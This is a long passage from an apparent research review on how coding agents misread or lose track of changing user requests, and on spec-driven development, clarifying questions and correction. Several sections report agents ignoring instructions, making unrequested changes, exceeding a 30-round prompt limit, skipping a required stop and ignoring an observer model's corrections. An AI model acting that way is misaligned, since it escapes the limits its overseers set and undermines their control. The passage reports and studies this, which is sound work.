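Repeating the facts helped, but less than restating them in a new conversation. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 93.0 percent with the complete request and 59.1 percent when the request arrived in pieces. A final message repeating every piece raised the score to 76.6 percent. When the same pieces were listed at the start of a new conversation, the model scored 90.9 percent. It had the same information in the last two cases, so the old conversation lowered its score by roughly 14 points.

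### Misread intent as the cause

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (February 2026) offer a different explanation in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*. They argue that early guessing is reasonable for a model trained to be helpful, because a typical user wants a provisional answer rather than a string of questions. This causes problems when the user differs from the typical one. A model may also mistake a short follow-up message for approval of its assumptions.

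In their account, success depends on two separate abilities, which can be simplified to:

chance of success = chance of inferring the intent × chance of carrying it out

GPT-5.2 scored 92.7 percent on complete requests and 48.5 percent on piecemeal ones. If misreading the user's intent caused the whole drop, the model interpreted about 52 percent of the piecemeal requests correctly (48.5 divided by 92.7) and succeeded on 92.7 percent of those.

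To test the idea, the researchers had a second model rewrite the conversation so far as one complete request for the assistant, following rules drawn from a few earlier failed conversations. This raised GPT-5.2's score to 72.6 percent, recovering a little over half of the loss. The two other models they tested recovered about 60 percent of their losses. A tool that stored facts from the conversation and retrieved them later barely helped the one model they tried it on, so forgetting is probably not the main problem.

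Liu and colleagues go further and argue that larger or better-trained models cannot close the gap, because the conversation lacks the information needed to infer the intent. That is true of the shop owner's original request. It fits the experiments less well, because the simulated user eventually reveals every piece of that information, and a model that combined the pieces correctly could infer the intent.

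### How current models compare

Newer models have improved at coding in conversation, but not on every kind of task. In *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) repeated the piecemeal test in September 2026 with eight models and 414 tasks. Average accuracy still fell from 91.7 to 55.4 percent. On short coding tasks, though, GPT-5.6 Luna fell only from 96 to 93 percent and Claude Sonnet 5 from 97 to 88. Much of the average loss came from database queries and tool use. On split database tasks, seven of the eight models scored between 36 and 43 percent regardless of their general strength, which suggests that the way the tasks were split may limit the score.

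The study also tested what happens when users think aloud. In one version, the user proposed a change and then rejected it, so the correct answer stayed the same. Accuracy fell by another 8 points, and about 60 percent of the new errors contained the rejected idea. When the user accepted the change instead, accuracy fell by 5.6 points, and some of the wrong answers contained the requirement that the change had replaced. An owner who writes "maybe just deactivate them, no, erase the data" may therefore get a worse result than one who states only the final decision.

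Even harmless discussion can lower a model's performance. Two clarifying questions about a function's required name cut Sonnet 5's coding score from 88 to 58 percent, though they didn't change the task. GPT-5.6 Luna lost one point. The graders required the exact name, so Sonnet 5's programs may have failed only because of the name.

These tasks ask for a single function. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) also included 50 repairs to real codebases, in conversations where the user added details, revised them and switched to related tasks, with six changes in all. GPT 5.5 solved 80 percent, three repairs fewer than the 86 percent it solved when given the final request directly. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved one fewer. Three other models dropped to zero, and the researchers report that several agents ran out of tool calls before finishing. When the user only revised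 details, GPT 5.5 did slightly better than on the original request. Switching tasks reduced performance more, especially in arithmetic.

Strong models therefore seem able to handle a changed detail in a coding session, but it is less clear how they cope when the change alters the purpose of the earlier work. The loss is not inevitable outside coding either. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) examined systems that look up documents before answering and found at least one model that kept nearly all of its single-request performance.

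Averages can also hide failures. *SpecPath* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents the same final requirements in different ways. In one task, a program had to raise an error if a required password or key was missing. Some agents received that rule directly, while others first received a request for the old behaviour and then an explicit instruction replacing it. The agents started coding only after the last message, so no earlier code could mislead them.

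Average success was almost identical, at 78.8 percent for the direct version and 78.7 percent for the others. But in 35 of 100 cases where an agent succeeded with the direct version, it failed on at least one of four equivalent histories. Some of this is probably chance, since an agent that failed one run in ten at random would fail at least one of four about 34 percent of the time. The study covered only five tasks, so it is better evidence that one successful run tells us little about the next than that revisions confuse agents.

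### Finding the misunderstanding

A user who rejects a result often doesn't know which earlier exchange went wrong. Morosini, Sun and Perakis (2026), in *Where Did We Go Wrong?*, developed a way to locate it. Their method, Loci, treats a conversation as a series of interpretations, each of which rules out some of the things the user might want. After a rejection, it estimates how likely each possible intention is and scores every interpretation:

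suspicion = total probability of the intentions that the interpretation ruled out

Suppose an agent has recorded that "delete" means "deactivate" and that invoices must stay. If the possible user intentions that conflict with the first interpretation have a combined probability of 90 percent, and those that conflict with the second have 10 percent, the first is more likely to be wrong. Loci drops an interpretation that is very likely to be wrong, asks the user to confirm one that is moderately likely to be wrong, and otherwise carries on.

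Researchers tested Loci, a method for finding which of a model's interpretations is most likely to be wrong, on guessing games in which they had planted many errors. In failed games, the interpretation Loci ranked as most suspect was wrong 74.4 percent of the time, compared with 62.8 percent for the best alternative method. Recovery took 41 percent fewer exchanges with Loci than when a model looked for the errors in its own conversations. A model that misread an answer may misread it again when it looks for the mistake.

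The experiments used small models and tasks with a fixed list of possible intentions, such as guessing an animal or booking a hotel. Software requests have no such list. A developer can still apply the principle by asking the agent to list its interpretations and checking the ones that most of the work depends on.

### Existing code as an instruction

Starting a new conversation removes the old messages, but the agent still reads the codebase, which contains the code it wrote earlier. Following existing patterns is usually good, because a consistent codebase is easier to maintain. But when the pattern is itself the mistake, following it makes the mistake harder to correct.

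Few studies have directly measured whether a model becomes harder to correct as the work goes on, but two results from earlier sections suggest that it does. When Konstantinou and colleagues showed models faulty code with a correct description, the models wrote tests that mostly followed the code. In BOBA-Bench, starting a new conversation on faulty code did not undo the harm to later requests.

The correction also has to reach every place that depends on the wrong meaning of "delete":

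| Place | What it does now | What the correction requires |
|---|---|---|
| "Delete my account" button | Marks the customer as inactive | Erase the personal data and keep the invoices |
| Customers who already pressed it | Their data is still stored | Erase it in a separate, one-off operation |
| Sign-in page | Reactivates returning customers | A decision from the owner about what "coming back" means |
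| Catalogue export | Sends every customer's address | Leave out deleted customers and ask the printing company to remove its copies |
| Tests | Expect the customer's data to survive | Rewrite them to expect an erased address |

An agent can search for every use of the "inactive" field and find the button, the sign-in page and most of the tests. The search will miss the export, which reads the whole customer table and doesn't use the field. Changing the button also does nothing for people who pressed it in the past three weeks. An owner who tests the correction by deleting a new account would see the address disappear and might think the problem was solved.

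The tests can lead the agent to reintroduce the mistake. When the old tests for returning customers fail, the agent may assume its new code is wrong and restore the data to make them pass. The owner has to tell the agent that those tests check for behaviour nobody wants any more.

### Reluctance and lost understanding

People may resist discarding work that looks finished. They may also accept a small repair because they no longer understand the code well enough to judge a larger one. Both explanations are plausible, but there is little direct evidence for either from work with coding agents.

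The evidence for lost understanding is stronger. Reviewers in the survey by Newman and colleagues reported that they now more often meet developers who can't explain their own changes. A developer who can't explain the customer table is unlikely to know that the export depends on it.

Evidence for reluctance is weaker. Users in SWE-chat discarded about four in ten of the lines their agents produced, which suggests that many have little attachment to generated code. But this figure does not show whether they are as willing to discard an agent's code after they have spent days reviewing it or have promised the feature to customers.

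### How long an answer stays useful

The obstacles so far suggest that the agent should receive missing information early. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (May 2026), Gulati, Gupta and colleagues tested how early, using 84 task variants that each had one part of the request removed. They first measured how many actions an agent needed with the complete request. In further runs, they withheld the missing part and supplied it after 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 percent of that number of actions, in a message that sounded like an afterthought from the user. The agent could not ask for it, so its skill at noticing gaps did not affect the results.

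The table shows the percentage of cases in which an agent succeeded at least once in three attempts. "Goal" means what the agent should produce, "input" means which data or source it should use, and "constraint" means a rule it must follow.

| Tasks and missing part | Complete request | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Never supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short tool tasks, goal | 80 | 78 | 50 | 44 | 39 | 39 | 40 |
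| Short tool tasks, input | 57 | 46 | 36 | 36 | 32 | 25 | 33 |
| Code repair, goal | 83 | 86 | 81 | 67 | 81 | 71 | 46 |
| Code repair, input | 83 | 100 | 92 | 79 | 79 | 75 | 63 |
| Code repair, constraint | 81 | 81 | 74 | 74 | 74 | 68 | 56 |

The paper's main finding is that information about the goal loses nearly all its value after 10 percent of the run, while information about inputs keeps some until about 50 percent. Both results come from the short tool tasks, which take 6 to 20 actions. In those tasks, supplying the goal at 10 percent of the run restored almost full performance, but three-quarters of that benefit was gone by 30 percent. The claim about inputs rests on a small difference. When that information was supplied at the halfway point, success was 3 percentage points higher than without it, or about one case out of 28.

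Code repair was far more forgiving. A goal that arrived at 90 percent still raised success from 46 to 71 percent. The study's model of the problem suggests why:

remaining value ≤ initial value × (1 − share of actions already committed)

If knowing the goal from the start would add 40 points, and half the actions so far depended on a wrong guess, correcting the agent now can add at most 20. The formula assumes that the agent cannot undo those actions, which is reasonable for a message already sent but not for a file, which the agent can edit again. So a correction near the end of an hour-long run on the shop's code could still fix the result, unless the agent had already sent the customer list to the printing company.

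The code-repair results come from only 21 to 31 combinations of task and model per row, and they vary erratically from one point to the next. Some repairs needed only one action, so all five messages arrived at the same moment, which flattens the curve. Late information led to more wasted work even when it came in time to fix the result. The number of early actions with no counterpart in the fully informed run rose from 0.7 to 10.4 as the message moved from 10 to 90 percent.

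In a separate experiment, agents doing simulated office work could choose whether and when to ask questions, over 100 sessions per model. GPT-5.2 asked in 52 percent of sessions, and its first question came, on average, 43 percent of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23 percent, with its first question at the halfway point on average. Gemini 3 Flash never asked. These averages are well past the 10 percent mark, but the comparison is rough because the timing of goal information had made no reliable difference in the office tasks. All three models are also about a year old.

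GPT-5.2 asked more questions than Sonnet 4.5 but succeeded in fewer sessions (3 percent versus 11 percent). Its questions may have been worse, or it may have been weaker at these tasks for other reasons.

### Correction by a second model

A team can have another model watch the agent instead of waiting for a person to notice a problem. *Wink* (Nanda, Maddila and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Meta uses to do this. Every few steps, an observer model reads the record of the agent's work so far, while the agent keeps working. If the observer finds misbehaviour, the system inserts a corrective message that the developer doesn't see.

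The researchers first sampled nearly 43,000 records of agents at work and found misbehaviour in about 29 percent. In 16 percent, the agent had not followed instructions, and in 7 percent it had made changes that nobody requested. The other problems were failed tool calls and repetitive loops. In one case, a developer had told the agent to use a particular review tool, but the agent began reading the code by hand. It switched to the tool after the observer pointed this out.

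The agent recovered in 91 percent of cases after a single intervention, and in 79 percent of cases where the system had to intervene several times. For departures from the developer's instructions, the rates were 88 and 79 percent. An agent counted as recovered if a language model judged that the misbehaviour had stopped and that the agent was making progress over the next 15 steps, so the finished code could still be wrong. Some agents also corrected themselves before the message arrived, so the rates partly reflect recoveries that would have happened anyway.

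In a 15-day live trial, Meta switched the system on for half of its traffic. With it on, developers stepped in 4.2 percent less often per session, and agents used 5.3 percent fewer tokens, the units of text that models process. These savings are useful at Meta's scale but much smaller than the recovery rates might suggest. The most common reason agents failed to recover was that they ignored the corrective message, which happened in 37 percent of the failures the team examined.

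Wink compares an agent's work with what the developer wrote, so it could within minutes catch an agent that ignored the sentence "erase the personal data". In the shop's case, the observer would have the same bare request as the agent and would probably accept a deactivation switch.

### Whether late fixes cost more

Software engineers long believed that the cost of fixing an error rises steeply with time. The best-known figures come from Barry Boehm's *Software Engineering Economics* (1981), which drew on large projects at companies such as TRW and IBM. In those projects, fixing a requirements error after release could cost about 100 times as much as fixing it while the team was still discussing requirements. For smaller projects, the ratio was closer to five.

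Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016), in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, tested the rule on 171 projects from 2006 to 2014. They found that issues teams resolved in later phases did not consistently take much more effort than those they resolved soon after introducing them. They suggest that the steep rise in effort may be a relic of older ways of working, or may occur only in certain kinds of project.

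The teams in the 2016 study followed a method in which developers log their time and defects and review their work early, so they may have caught the most expensive errors before much depended on them. A log of resolved issues also leaves out misunderstandings nobody recognised. Still, the result is good reason not to apply Boehm's factor of 100 to coding agents, whose output neither study covers.

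Both findings make sense if the effort needed to fix an error depends more on what a team has built on it than on its age. A wrong rounding rule in a function that nothing else uses takes a few minutes to fix whenever it is found. The deactivation switch became harder to correct with each feature that relied on it. An agent can add such features in an afternoon, so the phases of a traditional project are a poor guide to how late a correction is.

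### Patching or starting again

When code was slow to write, developers threw it away only as a last resort. An agent can now regenerate a feature in an hour, so starting again from a corrected specification has become a realistic choice. A developer can also keep the code and restart only the conversation. This easily removes the discarded ideas from the agent's context, as long as the developer writes down everything the agent still needs.

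The results from Laban and colleagues support starting a new conversation, though newer models probably gain less from this on coding tasks, where their performance drops less over multiple turns.

Restarting sets work back less when the lost information is easy to replace. In Morosini and colleagues' comparison, an assistant that started over in free-form guessing games needed about 42 further exchanges to reach the right answer, while one that repaired selected interpretations needed 8. Restarting discards useful answers along with the misread ones, and it may lead to the same failure again. In hotel and similar bookings, where the user can restate a handful of preferences, restarting took 3.2 exchanges and repair took 2.6. A written specification makes a software project more like the booking case, because the agent can reread the decisions without anyone having to remember them.

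Discarding the code as well takes more than the hour needed to regenerate it, because a reviewer has to read all the new code. Suppose the shop's four features come to 3,000 lines and the correction would change 400 of them. At 400 lines an hour, a reviewer can read the patch in one hour but needs seven and a half for a complete rewrite. The patch's reviewer also has to look for places the patch should have changed, such as the export, but has already seen the rest of the code.

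A rewrite also reopens questions the owner thought were settled. Wu counted nearly four unstated assumptions in a typical small task, so four features would contain about 15 at that rate. The owner may have corrected some of them the first time, perhaps by asking for a confirmation message before deletion or a different date format on invoices. Unless those corrections are in the specification, the agent will guess again, and may guess differently. Fixes that reviewers made by hand are lost in the same way.

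Patching preserves these decisions, but it leaves the agent working in code built on the old assumption, and repairs can break behaviour that worked, as they sometimes did in BOBA-Bench. A restart therefore makes most sense early, before people have reviewed much or users depend on the result, and when the wrong assumption runs through most of the code. If the owner had found the address an hour after the agent finished, the sensible response would have been to discard the feature and send a better request.

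After three weeks, the shop is better off rewriting some parts and patching others. The owner can open a new conversation, state the rule about personal data and invoices, and have the agent rewrite the deletion feature from scratch. The newsletter can stay as it is. The sign-in page and the export need patches, which the owner should check against the customer table. The addresses of people who have already deleted their accounts need a separate clean-up either way.

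## Writing and agreeing a specification before the code

The shop could have avoided that repair work if the owner had read one sentence before the agent wrote any code: "On confirmation, mark the customer as inactive and keep the record." Spec-driven development is meant to give someone the chance to object to such a sentence. The developer and the agent write down what the software should do, and the agent starts building only after a person approves the text.

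Software engineers have recommended writing the specification before the code for about fifty years. Many projects skipped this step because specifications took a long time to write and soon went out of date. Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced* that agents may have removed the first obstacle, since an agent can draft a specification in minutes and build from ordinary prose. The researchers, from Carnegie Mellon University and Google, found specification files in more than 73,000 public GitHub repositories, almost all of them added since the start of 2025. A single app generator accounts for nearly 14,000 of the repositories.

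### From purpose to finished code

*Spec-Driven Development* (Piskala, 2026), a guide for practitioners, describes the usual order: decide what the software should do, decide how to build it, build it in small pieces, and check the result against the specification. GitHub's *Spec Kit*, a free toolkit that works with more than 30 coding agents, adds a separate task list before building starts.

| Stage | Resulting document | Main reader | Errors it can expose |
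|---|---|---|---|
| State purpose and behaviour | Specification, with conditions for accepting the result | The person who wants the feature | A wrong meaning of "delete", a missing rule about invoices |
| Plan the design | Technical plan covering data, components and interfaces | A developer who knows the codebase | A design that would lose the invoices when it erases the customer |
| Split the work | Task list | The developer | A requirement that no task covers, a task nobody wanted |
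| Implement | Code and tests for each task | The code reviewer | Implementation errors |
| Check against the specification | List of remaining gaps | The developer, and the owner if the text itself is wrong | Requirements the agent skipped |

The owner has the best chance of catching the wrong meaning of "delete" at the first stage, because at each later stage somebody compares the work with an earlier document. If the specification describes a deactivation switch, a plan for one will match it, even if the owner meant something else.

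Spec Kit has optional commands for finding problems before coding. One has the agent clarify vague points in the specification, and another compares the specification, plan and task list with each other. After coding, the "converge" command compares the code with all three documents and adds any missing work to the task list. The developer repeats the coding and this check until nothing is missing. An agent performs these comparisons, so their reliability depends on how well it interprets the text.

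### A specification for the "Delete my account" button

Suppose the owner types the same bare request as before, but the agent has to draft a specification first. The table shows a plausible draft and the owner's corrected version.

| Part | Agent's draft | After the owner's corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Let customers close their account | Let customers have their personal data erased |
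| Behaviour | On confirmation, mark the customer as inactive | On confirmation, erase the name, e-mail address, delivery addresses and saved card |
| Behaviour | Inactive customers cannot sign in | Deleted customers cannot sign in |
| Behaviour | Keep the customer record and all invoices | Keep all invoices |
| Accept if | Sign-in fails after deletion | Sign-in fails, and the customer's address appears nowhere in the database except on invoices |
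| Out of scope | Reopening a closed account | Letting former customers return |
| Open question | None | Should old invoices keep the name and address? (Ask the accountant) |

The line "Keep the customer record and all invoices" exposes the misunderstanding because it specifies what will happen to the data. The purpose line might not have exposed it, since an owner could easily think "close" and "delete" mean the same thing. A draft containing only "delete the account when the customer confirms" would not have helped, because it repeats the ambiguous word. The owner should therefore ask for each behaviour to be written as a result somebody could check, including results that don't appear on the screen.

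The correction also brings up the question about invoices while it is still cheap to answer.

When several people work on a feature, each may have a different version of it in mind. Microsoft (2025), which promotes spec-driven development, gives the example of a team asked to build "notification preferences". The product manager expected a separate switch for each channel, the backend engineer built a single on/off switch, and the frontend developer assumed the feature would use the user's operating system settings. A shared written specification would have given them specific points to dispute before writing the code.

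### Planning modes

Several coding agents, including Claude Code and Cursor, have a planning mode that is a lighter version of the same procedure. The agent reads the codebase and proposes a plan, and the developer approves or corrects it before the agent edits the code. There may be no separate specification, and unless somebody saves the plan, later agents and colleagues may never see it.

For the shop, the plan might be to add a field to the customer table, change the sign-in page and add a button. A developer could infer from this that the addresses will stay in the database, but the owner might not, because the plan describes changes to the code and few of their consequences. Asking the agent to add one sentence on what happens to the customer's data would make the plan much more useful to the owner.

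Agarwal and colleagues suggest that much of the benefit of spec-driven development may come from people working out what they want before they delegate. If so, a planning mode should provide a similar benefit with less documentation. Nobody has properly tested this yet. The researchers propose comparing three groups: one that writes a specification and gives it to the agent, one that writes it and withholds it, and one that writes nothing.

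### What happens to the document afterwards

Böckeler (2025), in *Understanding Spec-Driven-Development*, distinguishes three uses of a specification. In spec-first development, a team writes a specification for a single task and then discards it. In spec-anchored development, the team keeps the document and updates it whenever the feature changes. In spec-as-source development, people edit only the specification, and a tool regenerates the code from it.

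Böckeler, an engineer at the consultancy Thoughtworks, tried three tools in September 2025. The table combines her description with later information about Spec Kit and Kiro from Agarwal and colleagues.

| | Spec Kit | Kiro | Tessl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker | GitHub | Amazon | Tessl |
| Form | Commands added to an existing agent | A separate code editor | Command-line tool, in private beta when Böckeler tried it |
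| Main documents | Project principles, specification, plan, task list | Requirements, design, task list | One specification for each code file |
| After the task | The team chooses whether to update the specification or keep it as a record | One specification per feature, updated as requirements change | People edit the specification and the tool regenerates the code |

The tools don't always work as their makers describe. At Spec Kit's launch, GitHub's *Spec-driven development with AI* (2025) promised "living, executable artifacts that evolve with the project". Böckeler noticed that the toolkit created a new branch of the codebase for every specification, which suggested that a specification would last only as long as one change. *Introducing Consort* (2026), which presents a competing framework, also classes Spec Kit as spec-first. GitHub didn't document the choice between updating and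 archiving specifications until June 2026.

Discarding the specification makes sense for a prototype or a one-off feature. Keeping it suits software that people will continue to change, as long as somebody updates it. In some specialised fields, people already routinely edit specifications instead of code. Piskala describes how car engineers design control systems as models in the program Simulink, test them in simulation and generate code that nobody edits by hand.

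For general software, that third approach is harder. Böckeler generated code several times from one Tessl specification and got different results, so she kept adding detail to make them more alike. In the shop, the tool could fill in any detail missing from the specification differently each time it regenerated the code. She also recalls model-driven development, an earlier attempt to generate business software from formal models. It never became popular because the models added too much overhead and too many constraints. Language models remove some of that overhead but are less predictable than the old generators.

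### Evidence that specifications help

The broadest independent evidence comes from Agarwal and colleagues, who interviewed 21 practitioners, eight of whom had built tools for spec-driven development, analysed 99 relevant Reddit posts and comments, and examined 266 active repositories. Most interviewees said that agents worked more reliably from a specification, but they could not tell how much of this was due to improvements in the models over the same period. One team on Reddit compared the method with direct prompting and found that it used two to three times as many tokens and took about twice as long. The team concluded, "We couldn't prove it improved the code." People who volunteer for interviews about a method are probably more enthusiastic about it than most, so the interviews may overstate the benefit.

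Controlled experiments show clearer gains, though in a setting unlike the shop's. In *SpecFirst*, Chen, Chang and colleagues (2026) had agents rebuild 200 existing command-line programs. The agents could run each program and read its documentation, but could not see its code. In the ordinary set-up, one agent explored the program and wrote the replacement in the same session. In the SpecFirst set-up, one agent only explored the program and wrote a specification, and a second agent then wrote the code with access to that specification.

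The researchers report that SpecFirst improved test pass rates by 6.9 to 21.3 percent. These are relative increases, and the gains in percentage points were smaller:

| Model | Tests passed without a separate specification | Tests passed with SpecFirst | Gain in points | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 33.7% | 40.8% | 7.2 | 48% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 27.5% | 31.4% | 3.9 | 56% |
| GPT-5.5 | 59.0% | 65.1% | 6.1 | 130% |
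| GPT-5.4-mini | 39.1% | 41.8% | 2.7 | 51% |

Early in an ordinary run to rebuild the program gomplate, the agent saw a list of all the program's function groups. It never mentioned six of those groups again and left them out of its version, which failed 126 tests. An agent with a specification file can look the list up again while it codes.

The gain may not come entirely from the specification, because SpecFirst also spends more on computation. Chen and colleagues point out that the ordinary agents stopped on their own, long before they reached their step limit, so a lack of time is unlikely to explain the difference. But a second agent that spent the same money without writing a specification might also have helped.

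The experiment also provides little evidence about misread intent, because the first agent could run the original program to see the right answer whenever the documentation was vague. The shop has no finished program to consult, so its agent would have to ask the owner.

*Skeleton Coding* (Golatkar, Achille and colleagues, 2026) compared specifications that described only what a program should do, in prose or tests, with specifications that also set out its structure, such as its parts, the functions in each and what each function must guarantee. On two benchmarks, describing only behaviour raised the share of tests passed by at most 9.4 percentage points. Describing structure raised it from 72 to 89 percent on SlopCodeBench and from 29 to 74 percent on the other.

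A specification that divides a program into steps can make faults easier to find. In a simplified case, a program has ten steps, each of which combines one yes-or-no input with the yes-or-no result of the previous step. There are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible sets of inputs, and a fault may show in the final answer for only one of them. If the specification names the steps, a developer can test each one separately. Each step has four possible combinations of inputs, so 40 small tests cover all ten.

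A team building a new feature would probably see smaller gains, because the researchers derived the specifications from finished programs, so the structural ones contained part of a working solution. Amazon employees led the study, and Amazon sells Kiro, although the results favour structural detail over the purely behavioural specifications often associated with such tools. Too much correct detail made the results worse, especially for smaller models. *CodeSpec* (2026) tested specifications that a computer can run. With these, 49.9 percent of tests passed on 200 feature tasks, compared with 46.1 percent for the best alternative.

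Reports from single teams are weaker evidence. OrangeLoops' *Spec-Driven Development with AI* (2026), an account of the company's own experiment with Spec Kit and Claude Code, concludes that the workflow works best when the scope and acceptance conditions are explicit before generation starts. That is plausible, but the experiment had no comparison project, so it doesn't show how much time the specification saved.

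### Is this waterfall planning again?

In waterfall development, a team completes the requirements for a whole project, then the design, then the code, so users may wait months or years to try anything. A tool that produces several planning documents before any code reminds many developers of waterfall. In Scott Logic's *Putting Spec Kit Through Its Paces* (2025), a developer who rebuilt one feature of a hobby app describes "a sea of markdown documents" and long waits for the agent. When Böckeler asked Kiro to fix a small bug, it produced four user stories (short descriptions of what a user wants) with 16 acceptance criteria.

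The comparison with waterfall fits a specification for a whole system much better than one for a single change. Waterfall's main problem was the long wait before people could learn from a working program. If the owner and the agent agree the specification for the deletion feature in 20 minutes and the agent builds it in an hour, the owner can try the feature the same afternoon and revise the specification. Spec Kit and OpenSpec, the two most common tools in the repositories that Agarwal and colleagues examined, both start a new specification for each change.

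That reply doesn't justify 16 acceptance criteria for a small bug. Both trials date from 2025. Spec Kit now has a shorter optional procedure for bugs, but a developer still has to match the amount of planning to the task.

### Specifications that nobody reads

An agent can write both specifications and code faster than a person can read them. Most of the tool users Agarwal and colleagues interviewed read specifications only partly or had other agents review them. In the repositories, bots wrote 68.5 percent of the line-by-line comments on specifications. Böckeler found Spec Kit's documents so repetitive that she would rather have reviewed the code.

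*Is This Code Mine?* (Pinto, de Freitas and Ribeiro, 2026) studied 18 pairs of students in a Latin American university course who had only one week to build an application of at least 100,000 lines with coding agents. The rules required a specification before each part of the code. Agents committed at least 69 percent of the 277 specifications, in one case after the prompt "you can write the spec". Only 48 percent of the students surveyed agreed that the specification described the system they wanted. One team rewrote its project history so that the specifications appeared to have come first.

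This case is extreme because of its deadline and size target, but it shows that a folder of specifications is weak evidence that anyone agreed to them. If the shop owner had approved the agent's draft without reading it, they would have approved the deactivation switch in writing.

Still, a short specification is far easier to read than the code. In a typical repository in the Agarwal study, specifications were about 670 words long, which takes about three minutes to read, while the code for a large feature can take hours. Agarwal and colleagues recommend that tools show the intended behaviour first and that people write or approve the acceptance criteria themselves, even when an agent writes everything else. So the shop's owner reads the middle rows of the table and leaves the technical plan to a developer.

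### Agents that break written rules

An agent can still ignore a specification. In the session logs, the failure developers objected to most often was breaking a stated rule. Chen and colleagues examined 50 failed tests from their experiment. In 52 percent, the specification was correct and complete but the code didn't follow it. In another 40 percent, the specification omitted the tested behaviour, described it wrongly or was too vague.

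Extra instructions may not solve the problem, because the agent can break those too. In *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow*, Abdo and Brom (2026) studied nine features they built with Claude Code, approving every document themselves. After each block of tasks, the main agent had to check for changes to files the tasks didn't cover, and stop if it found any. It recorded such changes in 11 of 247 checks but stopped in only four. Most of the changes came from Abdo and Brom's own requests during the work or from the computer's environment. The study has no comparison group, and more than half of the features produced books or research documents, so it is better evidence of how agents apply their own checks than of software quality.

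Software outside the agent can enforce some limits more dependably than a prompt can. Abdo and Brom cite a study of scientific programming in which one agent ran 67 rounds of work when only its prompt limited it to 30. *Introducing Consort* likewise argues that Consort's advantage lies in enforcement, and claims no advantage in the quality of its specifications.

Even without enforcement, a written rule is useful, because it gives the reviewer something to check the code against.

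### Documents that go out of date

Agarwal and colleagues distinguish two ways a specification and its code can disagree. Suppose the specification says that a session expires after 30 minutes. The code is wrong if the agent sets the limit to 60 minutes, but the specification is wrong if the team later decides on 60 minutes and changes only the code. An automated check can detect the mismatch in both cases, but a person has to decide which number is right.

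An outdated specification can be worse than none, because agents may follow it. Abdo and Brom cite an experiment with instruction files (general guidance for agents about a project) that were out of date. Without a corrective instruction, agents followed the old file instead of the existing code in 90.1 percent of their choices. In the shop, the owner might decide in conversation that invoices should keep customers' names after all. If the rule to remove them stays in the specification, a later agent may follow it and delete names the accountant needs.

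Teams can reduce this risk by keeping less of each specification. About 78 percent of the specifications in the repositories included details of how to build the software, and three-quarters of those named specific functions, files, data structures or library versions. These details change often, even when the intended behaviour does not. The shop could discard its technical plan once the feature is finished and keep the few lines about personal data and invoices. A team that cannot maintain even that much can archive the document with a date, so that nobody mistakes it for a description of the current program.

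### Finding out from a prototype

People can't always specify what they want until they see an attempt at it. Several practitioners told Agarwal and colleagues that their intentions became clearer as they read an agent's draft or watched the software take shape. Some built a prototype first when they had only a vague idea. One said that practice at making things helps people learn what they want to make.

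Agents make prototyping much faster. The shop owner could ask for three versions of the deletion page, try them with invented customers and choose one in half an hour. Writing a specification for each version would waste time. The owner can then describe the chosen version and have the agent build the real feature from that description.

It is better to throw away the prototype's code, because the agent will have filled its gaps with guesses that nobody has checked. The prototype also shows only what the owner can see, so the rule about personal data should be written into the specification even if everything else in it comes from the prototype.

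### When the extra work is worthwhile

Most practitioners in the interviews wrote specifications for large features but skipped them for bugs, small changes and one-off scripts. An estimated 82 percent of the specifications in the repositories described new features. GitHub's team similarly lets small fixes to Spec Kit go through ordinary review.

Size is a reasonable guide to how much planning the code needs, but it doesn't reliably predict how much harm a misunderstanding can do. The deletion feature needs only a few dozen lines, yet a mistake in it can go unnoticed for months and affect people who have already left the shop. Some practitioners instead decided by how much harm a failure could do, which would correctly favor writing a specification here. A specification is most useful when the person making the request can say what they want but would struggle to tell from the finished program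 whether they got it. This is often true of changes to permissions, payments and stored data.

Specifications also help when a feature passes between several people. In the few organisations where developers shared specifications with people in other roles, interviewees reported better mutual understanding. One product owner said, "Now I see what my developers are doing."

A one-line request is enough to change the colour of the "Delete my account" button, because the owner can see the result and ask for another colour. A dozen-line specification would be enough for the code that deletes the account, but the owner should read all of it before the agent starts. A planning mode suits much of the work between these two cases, provided somebody reads the plan.

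## Testing the request itself: questions, examples and formal specifications

The shop owner could have caught the mistake without reading any code if the agent had asked, "Should I erase the customer's data or only close the account?" The owner could also have reviewed an example of what the program would do. Or a developer could have stated the requirement precisely enough for a computer to check the code against it.

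### When agents can ask

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used a model to shorten 500 problem reports from open-source Python projects, removing details such as error messages. Agents then tried to fix each problem from the short report alone, the short report plus a conversation with a simulated user, or the full report. The conversation raised success by up to 74 percent over the short report alone. Claude Sonnet 4, given the conversation, succeeded 89 percent as often as it did with full reports. The simulated user could also name the files to change, which may account for part of the gain.

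In that comparison, the agents' instructions required them to ask. In a second test, each agent received either a short or a full report, chosen at random, and decided for itself whether to ask. The table shows how often the agents made the wrong decision.

| Model | Encouragement to ask | Didn't ask about a short report | Asked about a full report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Neutral | 44% | 8% |
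| Claude Sonnet 4 | Strong | 18% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Neutral | 81% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Strong | 10% | 36% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Neutral | 57% | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Strong | 6% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | Either | 100% | 0% |

Strong encouragement to ask questions helped Sonnet 4 distinguish the two kinds of report, but it mostly made Llama ask about everything, which would soon annoy a user.

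Later models had similar trouble. In *ClarifyCodeBench*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) deleted one to three necessary details from each of 419 small programming tasks. Each task required 1.6 questions on average, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 0.29, and 0.24 with extended reasoning. When three details were missing, the six models tested almost never asked about all three.

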